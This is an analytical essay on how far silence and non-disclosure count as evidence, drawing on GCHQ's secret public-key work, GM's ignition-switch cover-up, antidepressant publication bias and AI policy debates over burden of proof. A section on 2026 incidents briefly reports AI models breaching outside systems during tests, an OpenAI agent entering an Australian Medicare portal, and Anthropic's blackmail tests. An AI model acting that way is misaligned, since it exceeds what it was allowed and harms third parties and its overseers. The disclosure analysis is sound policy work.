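Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key securely. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976. Within two years, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published a practical method, now called RSA.

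Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. Campbell (1999) gives the dates in *Going to war over prime numbers*. James Ellis set out the principle in January 1970, Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson anticipated Diffie and Hellman's method in papers of 1974 and 1976. GCHQ published the first of these papers in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work when they did their own.

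GCHQ's silence lasted almost 28 years, much longer than the one Flyorov noticed, but outsiders could learn nothing from it. GCHQ did not normally publish its cryptography. Ellis wrote that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries have as little information as possible. Outsiders would have seen the same silence if GCHQ had made the discovery, tried and failed, or never thought of it. This case belongs in the top row of the table, where the reader expects no papers.

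The hints outsiders did get came from people talking. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of America's National Security Agency (NSA), had claimed that the agency discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and classified them. Nobody has substantiated that claim. After GCHQ's announcement, Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it was still unknown whether the NSA had the idea before learning of it from the British or the press. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recognized GCHQ's name for the method, "non-secret encryption". In *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, a 1997 mailing-list message, he recalled occasionally hearing people from the intelligence world use the term. Outsiders can learn more from a remark like that than from decades of silence from an agency that never publishes.

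Secrecy also made the discovery less useful to the people who had made it. Williamson wrote that he doubted the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Williamson could ask only colleagues with clearance, while an academic could have asked any specialist in the world. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first heard of digital signatures, which grew out of public-key cryptography, from *Scientific American*. Unpublished safety research at an AI company has the same weakness. Even a sincere reassuring finding may be wrong if few people have been able to check it. Anthropic revised one of its answers about training only after METR asked for details.

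Questions can remain after a silence ends. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ had released only electronic versions of its papers and refused to supply the originals, so historians couldn't check whether anyone had improved the wording or the dates. Diffie accepted the British claim anyway, and leading cryptographers thought it was probably correct in substance.

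Readers should therefore look for breaks in an AI developer's pattern of reporting. If a company reported a virology score for each of its last six models and leaves it out for the seventh, the reader is in something like Flyorov's position. Another year without a description of internal research means very little if the company has never described it. A break can still have a harmless cause, such as Google DeepMind's embargo.

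### General Motors and the ignition switch

Neither of those secrets was about a company hiding a danger from its customers. General Motors did that with a faulty ignition switch.

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt because a knock or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of its "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and stopped the airbags from inflating in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

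Engineers at the company had known about the switch for roughly a decade. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that for years they had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and not as a safety defect. For much of that time, GM had the facts but had not connected them to see that the airbags would fail too. By the spring of 2012, however, some employees did understand the potentially deadly defect. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to tell its regulator about the defect from then until February 2014, and it agreed to forfeit $900 million.

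An outsider couldn't have inferred much from the lack of a recall, because most cars have no open recall for their ignition switch. Crashes were much better evidence. In a 2007 crash report, a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that hadn't inflated. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family compared an old switch with a new one and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number, which had made the change very hard to notice. The regulator had reviewed reports of airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided not to open a formal investigation.

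GM stayed silent even though American law already required carmakers to report a safety defect within a few days of identifying it. Readers who assume that a legal duty guarantees disclosure will be too reassured by silence.

### Why scandals can't give a rate

Cases like this are well known because the silence hid something, so they don't show that companies' silences usually do. If a carmaker says nothing about its door handles for ten years and the handles turn out to be fine, newspapers won't report it.

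Suppose there are 1,000 corporate silences, and the public eventually learns of 20% of those that hid a danger and 0.1% of those that didn't.

| Silences that really hid a danger | Dangerous ones the public learns of | Harmless ones the public learns of | Share of known cases that hid a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.5 | over 99% |

The true share rises from 1% to 50%, but in every row most known cases are scandals. Outsiders can't work out the true share by counting scandals either, because ten exposures could come from 50 concealments that each had a 20% chance of exposure, or from 500 that each had a 2% chance.

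The known cases are also unusual in how they came out. The ignition switch left crashed cars, police reports and lawsuits. Concealment that leaves no such evidence is less likely to become famous, so the famous cases may make concealment look easier to expose than it is.

Flyorov's story has the same problem. People remember it because he was right. Anyone who noticed a gap in a journal and wrongly suspected a secret weapon would probably have been forgotten.

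### Counting every antidepressant trial

Finding out what silence usually means requires a list of all the studies that took place, whatever their results. American drug regulation provides something close to that. A company that wants approval for a new drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also receives the plan for each trial before it begins. The company therefore can't hide an unfavorable trial from the FDA or quietly change what the trial was supposed to measure.

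In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants to find 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched for each trial in the medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. A trial counted as favorable if the FDA judged that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance.

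| Trials, by the FDA's judgment | Published accurately | Published as if favorable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, favorable | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Older drugs, unfavorable or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |
| Newer drugs, favorable | 15 | – | 0 | 15 |
| Newer drugs, unfavorable or questionable | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

Among the trials of the older drugs, 22 of the 36 with unfavorable or questionable results went unpublished, compared with 1 of the other 38, a likelihood ratio of about 23. A reader who picked one of the 74 trials at random should have put the chance of an unfavorable or questionable result at 49%, then raised it to 96% on finding that the trial was unpublished.

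This ratio is imprecise because it depends on a single unpublished favorable trial. If there had been two, the ratio would have been about 12. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 160, and even that assumes the trials were independent, although the same companies ran many of them. The 2022 paper also counts 37 unfavorable older trials instead of 36, which would make the ratio 22. All of these figures indicate that non-publication was bad news, probably very bad news.

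The published articles were misleading too. Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared favorable. In the FDA's files, 51% of the 74 trials were favorable. Because 11 of the 36 trials that were not favorable also led to favorable-looking articles, such an article only about tripled the odds that the trial was favorable.

The ratio is so high because the companies behind the older antidepressants published 97% of their favorable trials, but only 39% of the others in any form. The imaginary AI developer in the earlier example, which publishes 70% of its good results and 20% of its bad ones, has a ratio of only 2.7. It hides a larger share of its bad results than the drug companies did, but its silence is much weaker evidence because it also leaves 30% of its good results unpublished, while the drug companies left out only one in 38.

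Nobody should apply the figure of 23 to AI safety tests, because it comes from an industry with a strong habit of publishing every success and holds only when the reader knows that a study took place.

### What changed with the newer drugs

Companies accurately published 47% of the unfavorable trials of the newer drugs, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. The published articles on the newer drugs also exaggerated their benefits less. Turner and colleagues measured the average difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, which let them combine trials that used different scales. For the older drugs, the average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones, it was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, and that gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

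Newer trials went unpublished less often, but all six that did were unfavorable. Because no favorable trial went unpublished, a simple ratio can't be calculated, but adding half a trial to each count, a common correction for small samples, gives a ratio of 13.

Five of those six were trials of one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had records of seven vilazodone trials, but only the two favorable ones had stand-alone reports in journals. The companies behind levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two newest drugs, published every trial accurately. For older drugs, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives the share of unpublished trials as zero for fluoxetine and 67% for bupropion. An industry-wide average can therefore be a poor guide to one company's silence.

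Two unfavorable trials of desvenlafaxine show how a company can publish results and still mislead. The drug's manufacturer combined the trials in one article and handled patients who had dropped out differently than planned, which made the combined result statistically significant. The results section opened with that finding and didn't report the separate, nonsignificant results until its fifth page. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method, the effect was small and not significant.

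Registration rules may explain part of the improvement. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would accept a trial only if its researchers had registered it in advance, and a 2007 US law made companies register many trials and post their results. Turner and colleagues think that these changes probably played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them. Enforcement was weak, and by the time of their paper the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results.

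Even this list of trials is incomplete. It comes from FDA files on approved drugs, so it leaves out drugs that companies abandoned, whose trials may well have gone worse. It also covers whether the drugs worked but not their side effects, which a reader interested in danger would want to know about. Earlier research by some of the same authors found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely or in ways that didn't match the FDA's records.

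No comparable list exists for safety tests of AI models. Such a list wouldn't have to contain dangerous details. If developers had to record the name and purpose of each test with an outside body before running it, readers could see which results were never published. A list would also have helped with METR's Frontier Risk Report, since companies could leave without outsiders knowing they had taken part.

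### How long the AI incidents of 2026 stayed private

Several AI incidents in 2026 became public months after they happened, which gives some idea of how long to wait before treating silence as reassuring. Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the company learned of it, when the company told the authorities, and when the public heard. The company has nothing to disclose until it learns of the incident, but from then on its silence is withholding, even if it only lasts long enough to investigate.

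| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached outside systems during tests | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic to the public | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini made intrusions during tests | May | September, when Google confirmed a press report | 13 to 22 weeks |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | 10 September, by OpenAI to the government | 10 to 14 weeks |

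(The ranges allow for any day of the month where only the month is given.)

In the Medicare case, OpenAI went at least a month, and possibly three, without knowing what its agent had done. It learned of the access in August, then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. If a journalist had asked in July whether any of its agents had entered an Australian government health system, OpenAI could have sincerely answered that it knew of no such case, but the same answer would have been a lie after it found out in August.

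A company's silence is therefore reassuring only if the company is both honest and able to notice what its models do. GM's engineers failed to notice a problem even though the company already had the information. An outsider who asks about incidents should also ask what the company monitors and how quickly it has noticed problems before.

For Anthropic and Google, the dates in the table don't show how much of the gap came before discovery and how much after, but the way the news came out gives a little more information. Anthropic announced its breaches itself, which is some evidence that it is willing to report bad news. Google confirmed its intrusions after a press report. This counts slightly against Google, because the longer a company waits to disclose something, the more likely a reporter is to publish it first. It doesn't prove that Google meant to keep the intrusions secret, since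 a reporter can also get ahead of a planned announcement.

Intrusions affect somebody else's computers, so the victim may find traces and report them whatever the developer decides. An alarming result on a private test of biological knowledge leaves no such traces. The absence of news is therefore better evidence against intrusions than against alarming test results, but it still isn't very strong, because the victims, like the developer, may not have noticed an intrusion.

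Delays like these also distort any count of recent incidents. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and somebody counts the public ones at the end of September.

| Month of the incident | True number | Chance that it is public by the end of September | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| July | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| August | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| September | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

The count falls by more than 90% although nothing has improved. Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors report cases late, and they correct for it by dividing each count by the share of cases they expect to have been reported by then. Here, dividing the six public incidents from June by 0.6 would give an estimate of ten.

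The correction requires knowing the share, which for AI incidents can be estimated only from those that eventually came out. If half of all incidents never become public, even a count made years later and corrected for delay will be half the true number. The three incidents in the earlier table give a rough idea of how long outsiders may wait for news, but not of how many incidents they will never hear about.

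## Whether missing proof of safety justifies action

In August 2024 the American congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote to California governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. They said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both and argues that demanding too much evidence can stop governments from getting any. People who want to restrict AI also argue from missing evidence, in their case evidence of safety.

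### Two arguments with the same gaps

Both sides usually state only the first and last lines of their argument. The lines in between are premises and conclusions they leave out.

| Step | Against strict rules | For restricting development |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nobody has published evidence of catastrophic risk | Nobody has published evidence of safety |
| Coverage | If the risk were real, somebody would have published evidence of it | If the models were safe, developers would have published evidence of it |
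| Belief | So the risk is probably small | So the models are probably dangerous |
| Burden of proof | People who want a restriction must prove the danger | People who build a model must prove that it is safe |
| Decision | So strict rules are premature | So governments should restrict development |

Some published evidence now bears on catastrophic risk from AI, including xAI's virology scores for Grok 4 and METR's finding about small rogue deployments. Anthropic has also published its reasons for thinking the risk from its models is low. People who say there is "no evidence" often mean there is no conclusive evidence.

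The coverage premise is weak whether silence is taken as evidence of safety or of danger. In the running example, the developer would publish an alarming study only 20% of the time, and even a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' could easily miss a real effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, because red-teamers often miss problems, particularly when they have little access or money. Missing proof of safety is also weak evidence of danger, because nobody can publish complete proof of safety, and a developer with a reassuring study may never write it up. In the example, silence raised the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to 24%, so danger was still unlikely.

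Forecasters reacted mildly to a "no evidence" headline during the pandemic. Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* describes a Financial Times article about a study that failed to show that the Omicron variant was less lethal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that it was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.66. The estimate soon recovered and reached 80%.

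Someone who gives up the coverage premise can still reach the same decision by relying entirely on the burden of proof. But then they have learned nothing about the danger from the missing evidence, and are only applying a rule about which side wins when neither can prove its case. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes using missing evidence to draw a conclusion from using it to trigger a presumption, and warns against confusing either with a negative result from an actual test.

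### Burden of proof and presumption

A person with the burden of proof must support a claim or give it up. A presumption moves that burden to the other side. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (Walton, 2008) describes a presumption as combining a fact with an accepted rule to reach a conclusion that stands until somebody produces evidence against it.

Walton compares two missing people. One disappears from his home in a city, and after a fixed number of years a court declares him dead. This is a presumption, made because the legal question has to be settled, even though he could easily be alive. The other gets lost in cold mountains where no lost hiker has ever survived a week. In this case, Walton thinks the lack of any sign of life may itself be evidence of death.

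Criminal courts work by presumption too. In *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, Wreen defends the logician Irving Copi against a critic of his claim that arguing from ignorance is a fallacy everywhere except in court. A jury that lacks proof of guilt must acquit, but the acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a legislature that rejects a bill for lack of proof hasn't found that AI is safe.

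Outside the courts, the parties often disagree about who has the burden of proof. Walton's example is a man accused of being a spy, who can hardly prove that he isn't one because spies hide the evidence. The man's best reply is to ask his accuser for proof. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) summarizes Walton's view that fallacious arguments from ignorance often shift the burden of proof to someone who will struggle to find genuine evidence.

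Requiring developers to prove the complete absence of catastrophic risk is unreasonable, like requiring an accused man to prove his innocence. But it is also unreasonable to require outsiders to prove the risk before any rule applies when developers hold most of the evidence and can keep it private. Under either requirement, the side with the burden of proof will lose, whether or not the models are dangerous.

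The law can divide the burden of proof in two, as Walton also describes. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court by the end of the trial, and the burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. A law could make developers produce their test results, which only they have, while leaving the regulator to show that a model is too dangerous to sell. Developers then wouldn't have to prove that a model is safe, which is impossible.

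*Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) points out that scientists who require very strong proof of an effect create a heavy presumption that there is none. That standard is reasonable in a journal, where a false discovery wastes other researchers' time, but a government that waits for the same level of proof may have to wait until people are hurt.

### Drugs and consumer goods

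Governments assign the burden of proof differently for different products. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so missing evidence keeps the drug off the market. Most consumer goods need no such approval and can stay on sale without that evidence, because a regulator generally has to show that a product is hazardous before removing it. Cars are closer to consumer goods, since carmakers certify their own vehicles.

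CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* gives the usual reason for making sellers prove safety, which is that too much care does less harm than too little. It adds that this requirement invites baseless objections. If a medicine has been in use for only ten years, nobody can prove that it has no long-term side effects, so it would be unreasonable to ask the manufacturer to. Drug regulators deal with this by requiring particular trials and judging the results. A company knows what it has to do, and approval doesn't mean the drug is harmless.

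Lighter regulation and strict approval both lead to mistakes. General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch for years under the lighter system. Strict approval can keep a useful drug from patients while its maker finishes the trials, and nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if they had got it sooner.

AI models resemble drugs in that the seller knows much more about the product than its customers do, and the harm could be severe. But a drug has a stated use and a measurable outcome, so a trial can answer most of a regulator's questions. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and nobody has agreed on tests that would establish whether it is safe enough. Regulators would have to choose those tests before they could copy drug approval.

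### The case for waiting

A restriction has drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It can delay medical research and better defenses against hacking, and small companies may be unable to afford the lawyers they need to comply. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argues that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but he is right that a restriction can only prevent the harm that AI adds.

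Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, who argue that putting a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

An unproven harm can justify any restriction if people are free to assume it is large enough. Suppose officials think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model will cause a loss of $1,000 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so they should accept any restriction that removes the risk for less than that. If somebody then imagines an equally likely loss a thousand times larger, the same reasoning justifies spending up to $1 trillion, although nobody has learned anything new.

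The restriction might also cause a catastrophe. It could give the lead to a less careful developer, or delay a system that would have helped stop a pandemic. If the restriction costs C, removes a chance p of a loss L, and adds a chance q of an equally large one, its net benefit is

(p − q) × L − C

When p and q are both guesses of around one in a million, nobody knows whether p − q is positive, and making L larger doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

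This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a lack of proof of safety is enough to justify a ban. It is much less convincing when there is evidence about p, such as a model outscoring virologists or attacking computers it was told to leave alone. Opponents of regulation should also have to support their own forecasts, because nobody has past data on how many cures a particular AI law would delay.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about them appears, so policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which could make such a threshold less useful.

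Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they report that several companies have already treated missing proof of safety as a reason to act in one narrow case. In 2025 they added safeguards to new models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

### Rules that produce evidence

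Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will overlook certain dangers. One cause is that companies disclose information selectively. For example, after Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

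Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily check whether a model insults a group, but subtler prejudice in its word choice is harder to detect. Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successful flights alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the same method as the rule of three.

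Casper and colleagues also blame the researchers' circumstances. AI researchers come from a narrow part of humanity and tend to benefit from new technology, and most computer science faculty in one study had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues present three quotations and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. The other two come from a doctor discussing tobacco in 1965 and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change.

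The resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments is striking, but it is weak evidence about AI, because someone who was right that the evidence was too thin would use much the same words. Hiscott (2025) largely agrees with Casper and colleagues, but concedes in *Smokescreen* that the tobacco comparison has limits because some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks. She adds, as a cynical explanation, that exaggerating the danger could persuade regulators to depend on those companies for advice. If so, the published evidence may be skewed toward alarm on some subjects and toward reassurance on others.

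Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now.

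They list 15 aims for such rules. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, bring in independent assessors and report serious incidents. The public would get redacted documents, and the authorities would get the full versions. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine aims, and Britain and the United States met one each. California's disclosure law has since filled some of the American gaps.

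The duty to assess risks matters because a duty only to publish can discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite showed. Casper and colleagues describe a similar incentive created by lawsuits, quoting legal advice that warns companies an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue them. A company that follows such advice will write less down, so lawmakers who want records have to require them.

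They expect two objections. The first is that the rules would be a burden, and they answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that disclosure would lead to harsher laws, and they answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. This second answer assumes that lawmakers would interpret the evidence well, and the news coverage of Anthropic's blackmail tests suggests that some people wouldn't.

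The first answer also depends on how the rules work in practice. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible", which is believable for a form. But a required outside assessment could delay a release for months if there were too few qualified assessors, and the process rule would then affect developers like a substantive one.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticize an article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors for its vague proposals and for not disclosing that five of them had ties to companies that regulation might affect. But in the passage they quote, Bommasani and colleagues call for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", which arguably doesn't include reporting rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for its lack of evidence, then signed California's disclosure law a year later.

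### When a change in belief changes the decision

Walton once heard a pilot tell passengers to fasten their seat belts because, although there was no evidence of more turbulence, it was better to err on the side of safety. The pilot could reasonably give that order while believing that the flight would probably be smooth, because a fastened belt is a small nuisance and an injury is serious.

In general, a precaution is worthwhile when

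probability of harm × loss averted > cost of the precaution

so the lowest probability that justifies it is its cost divided by the loss it would avert. Walton thinks a presumption in favor of safety can justify the pilot's order even if this sum comes out slightly against it. That is hard to defend if the sum already includes the injuries, but it makes sense as a rule of thumb for a pilot who can't estimate the chance of turbulence. It is less helpful for a government considering a precaution that costs far more than fastening a belt.

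The next table applies the formula to three invented precautions. It uses the running example, in which silence raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 24%. The loss averted is the harm the precaution would prevent if the model is dangerous.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | At 20% | At 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | $1 million | $25 million | 4% | Do it | Do it |
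| Delay the release | $11 million | $50 million | 22% | Don't | Do it |
| Withdraw the model | $60 million | $100 million | 60% | Don't | Don't |

A developer's silence changes only the regulator's decision about the delay, because the threshold for delay is the only one between the two estimates. The regulator should require the filter even if the developer publishes as much as usual, and shouldn't order a withdrawal just because the developer has published nothing.

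Silence matters even less when the possible losses are catastrophic. If the delay would avert a loss of $50 billion, the threshold for supporting it falls to about 0.02%, and anyone who thinks the chance of danger is near 20% should support it with or without the silence. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should still oppose it, because silence multiplied the odds of danger by only about 1.3 in the example, which would raise that chance to 1.3 in a million. These two people disagree about how likely a catastrophe was before anyone looked for a study, and they need much stronger evidence than a missing publication to settle it.

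### Asking for the result

A regulator who is unsure about the delay can also ask the developer what it found. If the developer must answer truthfully, it will give one of three answers, and the regulator can then choose the better decision.

| Answer | Chance of this answer, after silence | Chance of danger | Better decision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study was reassuring | 18% | 5% | Release | $0 |
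| The study was alarming | 24% | 50% | Delay | $14 million |
| There was no study | 59% | 20% | Release | $0 |

Asking first has an average net benefit of about $3.3 million, before subtracting the cost of asking. Delaying the model because of silence alone has an average net benefit of about $1.2 million, which is lower because the regulator would often delay a model that didn't need it. Asking is therefore better if it costs less than about $2.1 million, including any harm done while the regulator waits.

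If there was no study, the regulator could also require one. With the same odds as before, one in three such studies would be alarming and would justify a delay worth $14 million, so testing an untested model is worth up to about $4.7 million. In this example, most likely nobody did the study, so a rule that only makes developers disclose existing results would miss much of the benefit.

Asking is useful only if some answer would change the decision. All three answers leave the chance of danger above the 4% threshold for the filter, so the regulator should require the filter without waiting for an answer. None raises the chance to the 60% needed to withdraw the model. Timing also matters, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can't recall these models after release, so a regulator has to ask beforehand.

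The developer might also refuse to answer. It could no longer blame a lack of time to write a paper, because a few figures or the words "we didn't test this" would be enough. Suppose it would refuse 5% of the time if its study was reassuring, 50% if the study was alarming and 20% if there was no study. A refusal would then raise the regulator's estimate of danger from 24% to about 34%, well above the 22% needed to justify the delay.
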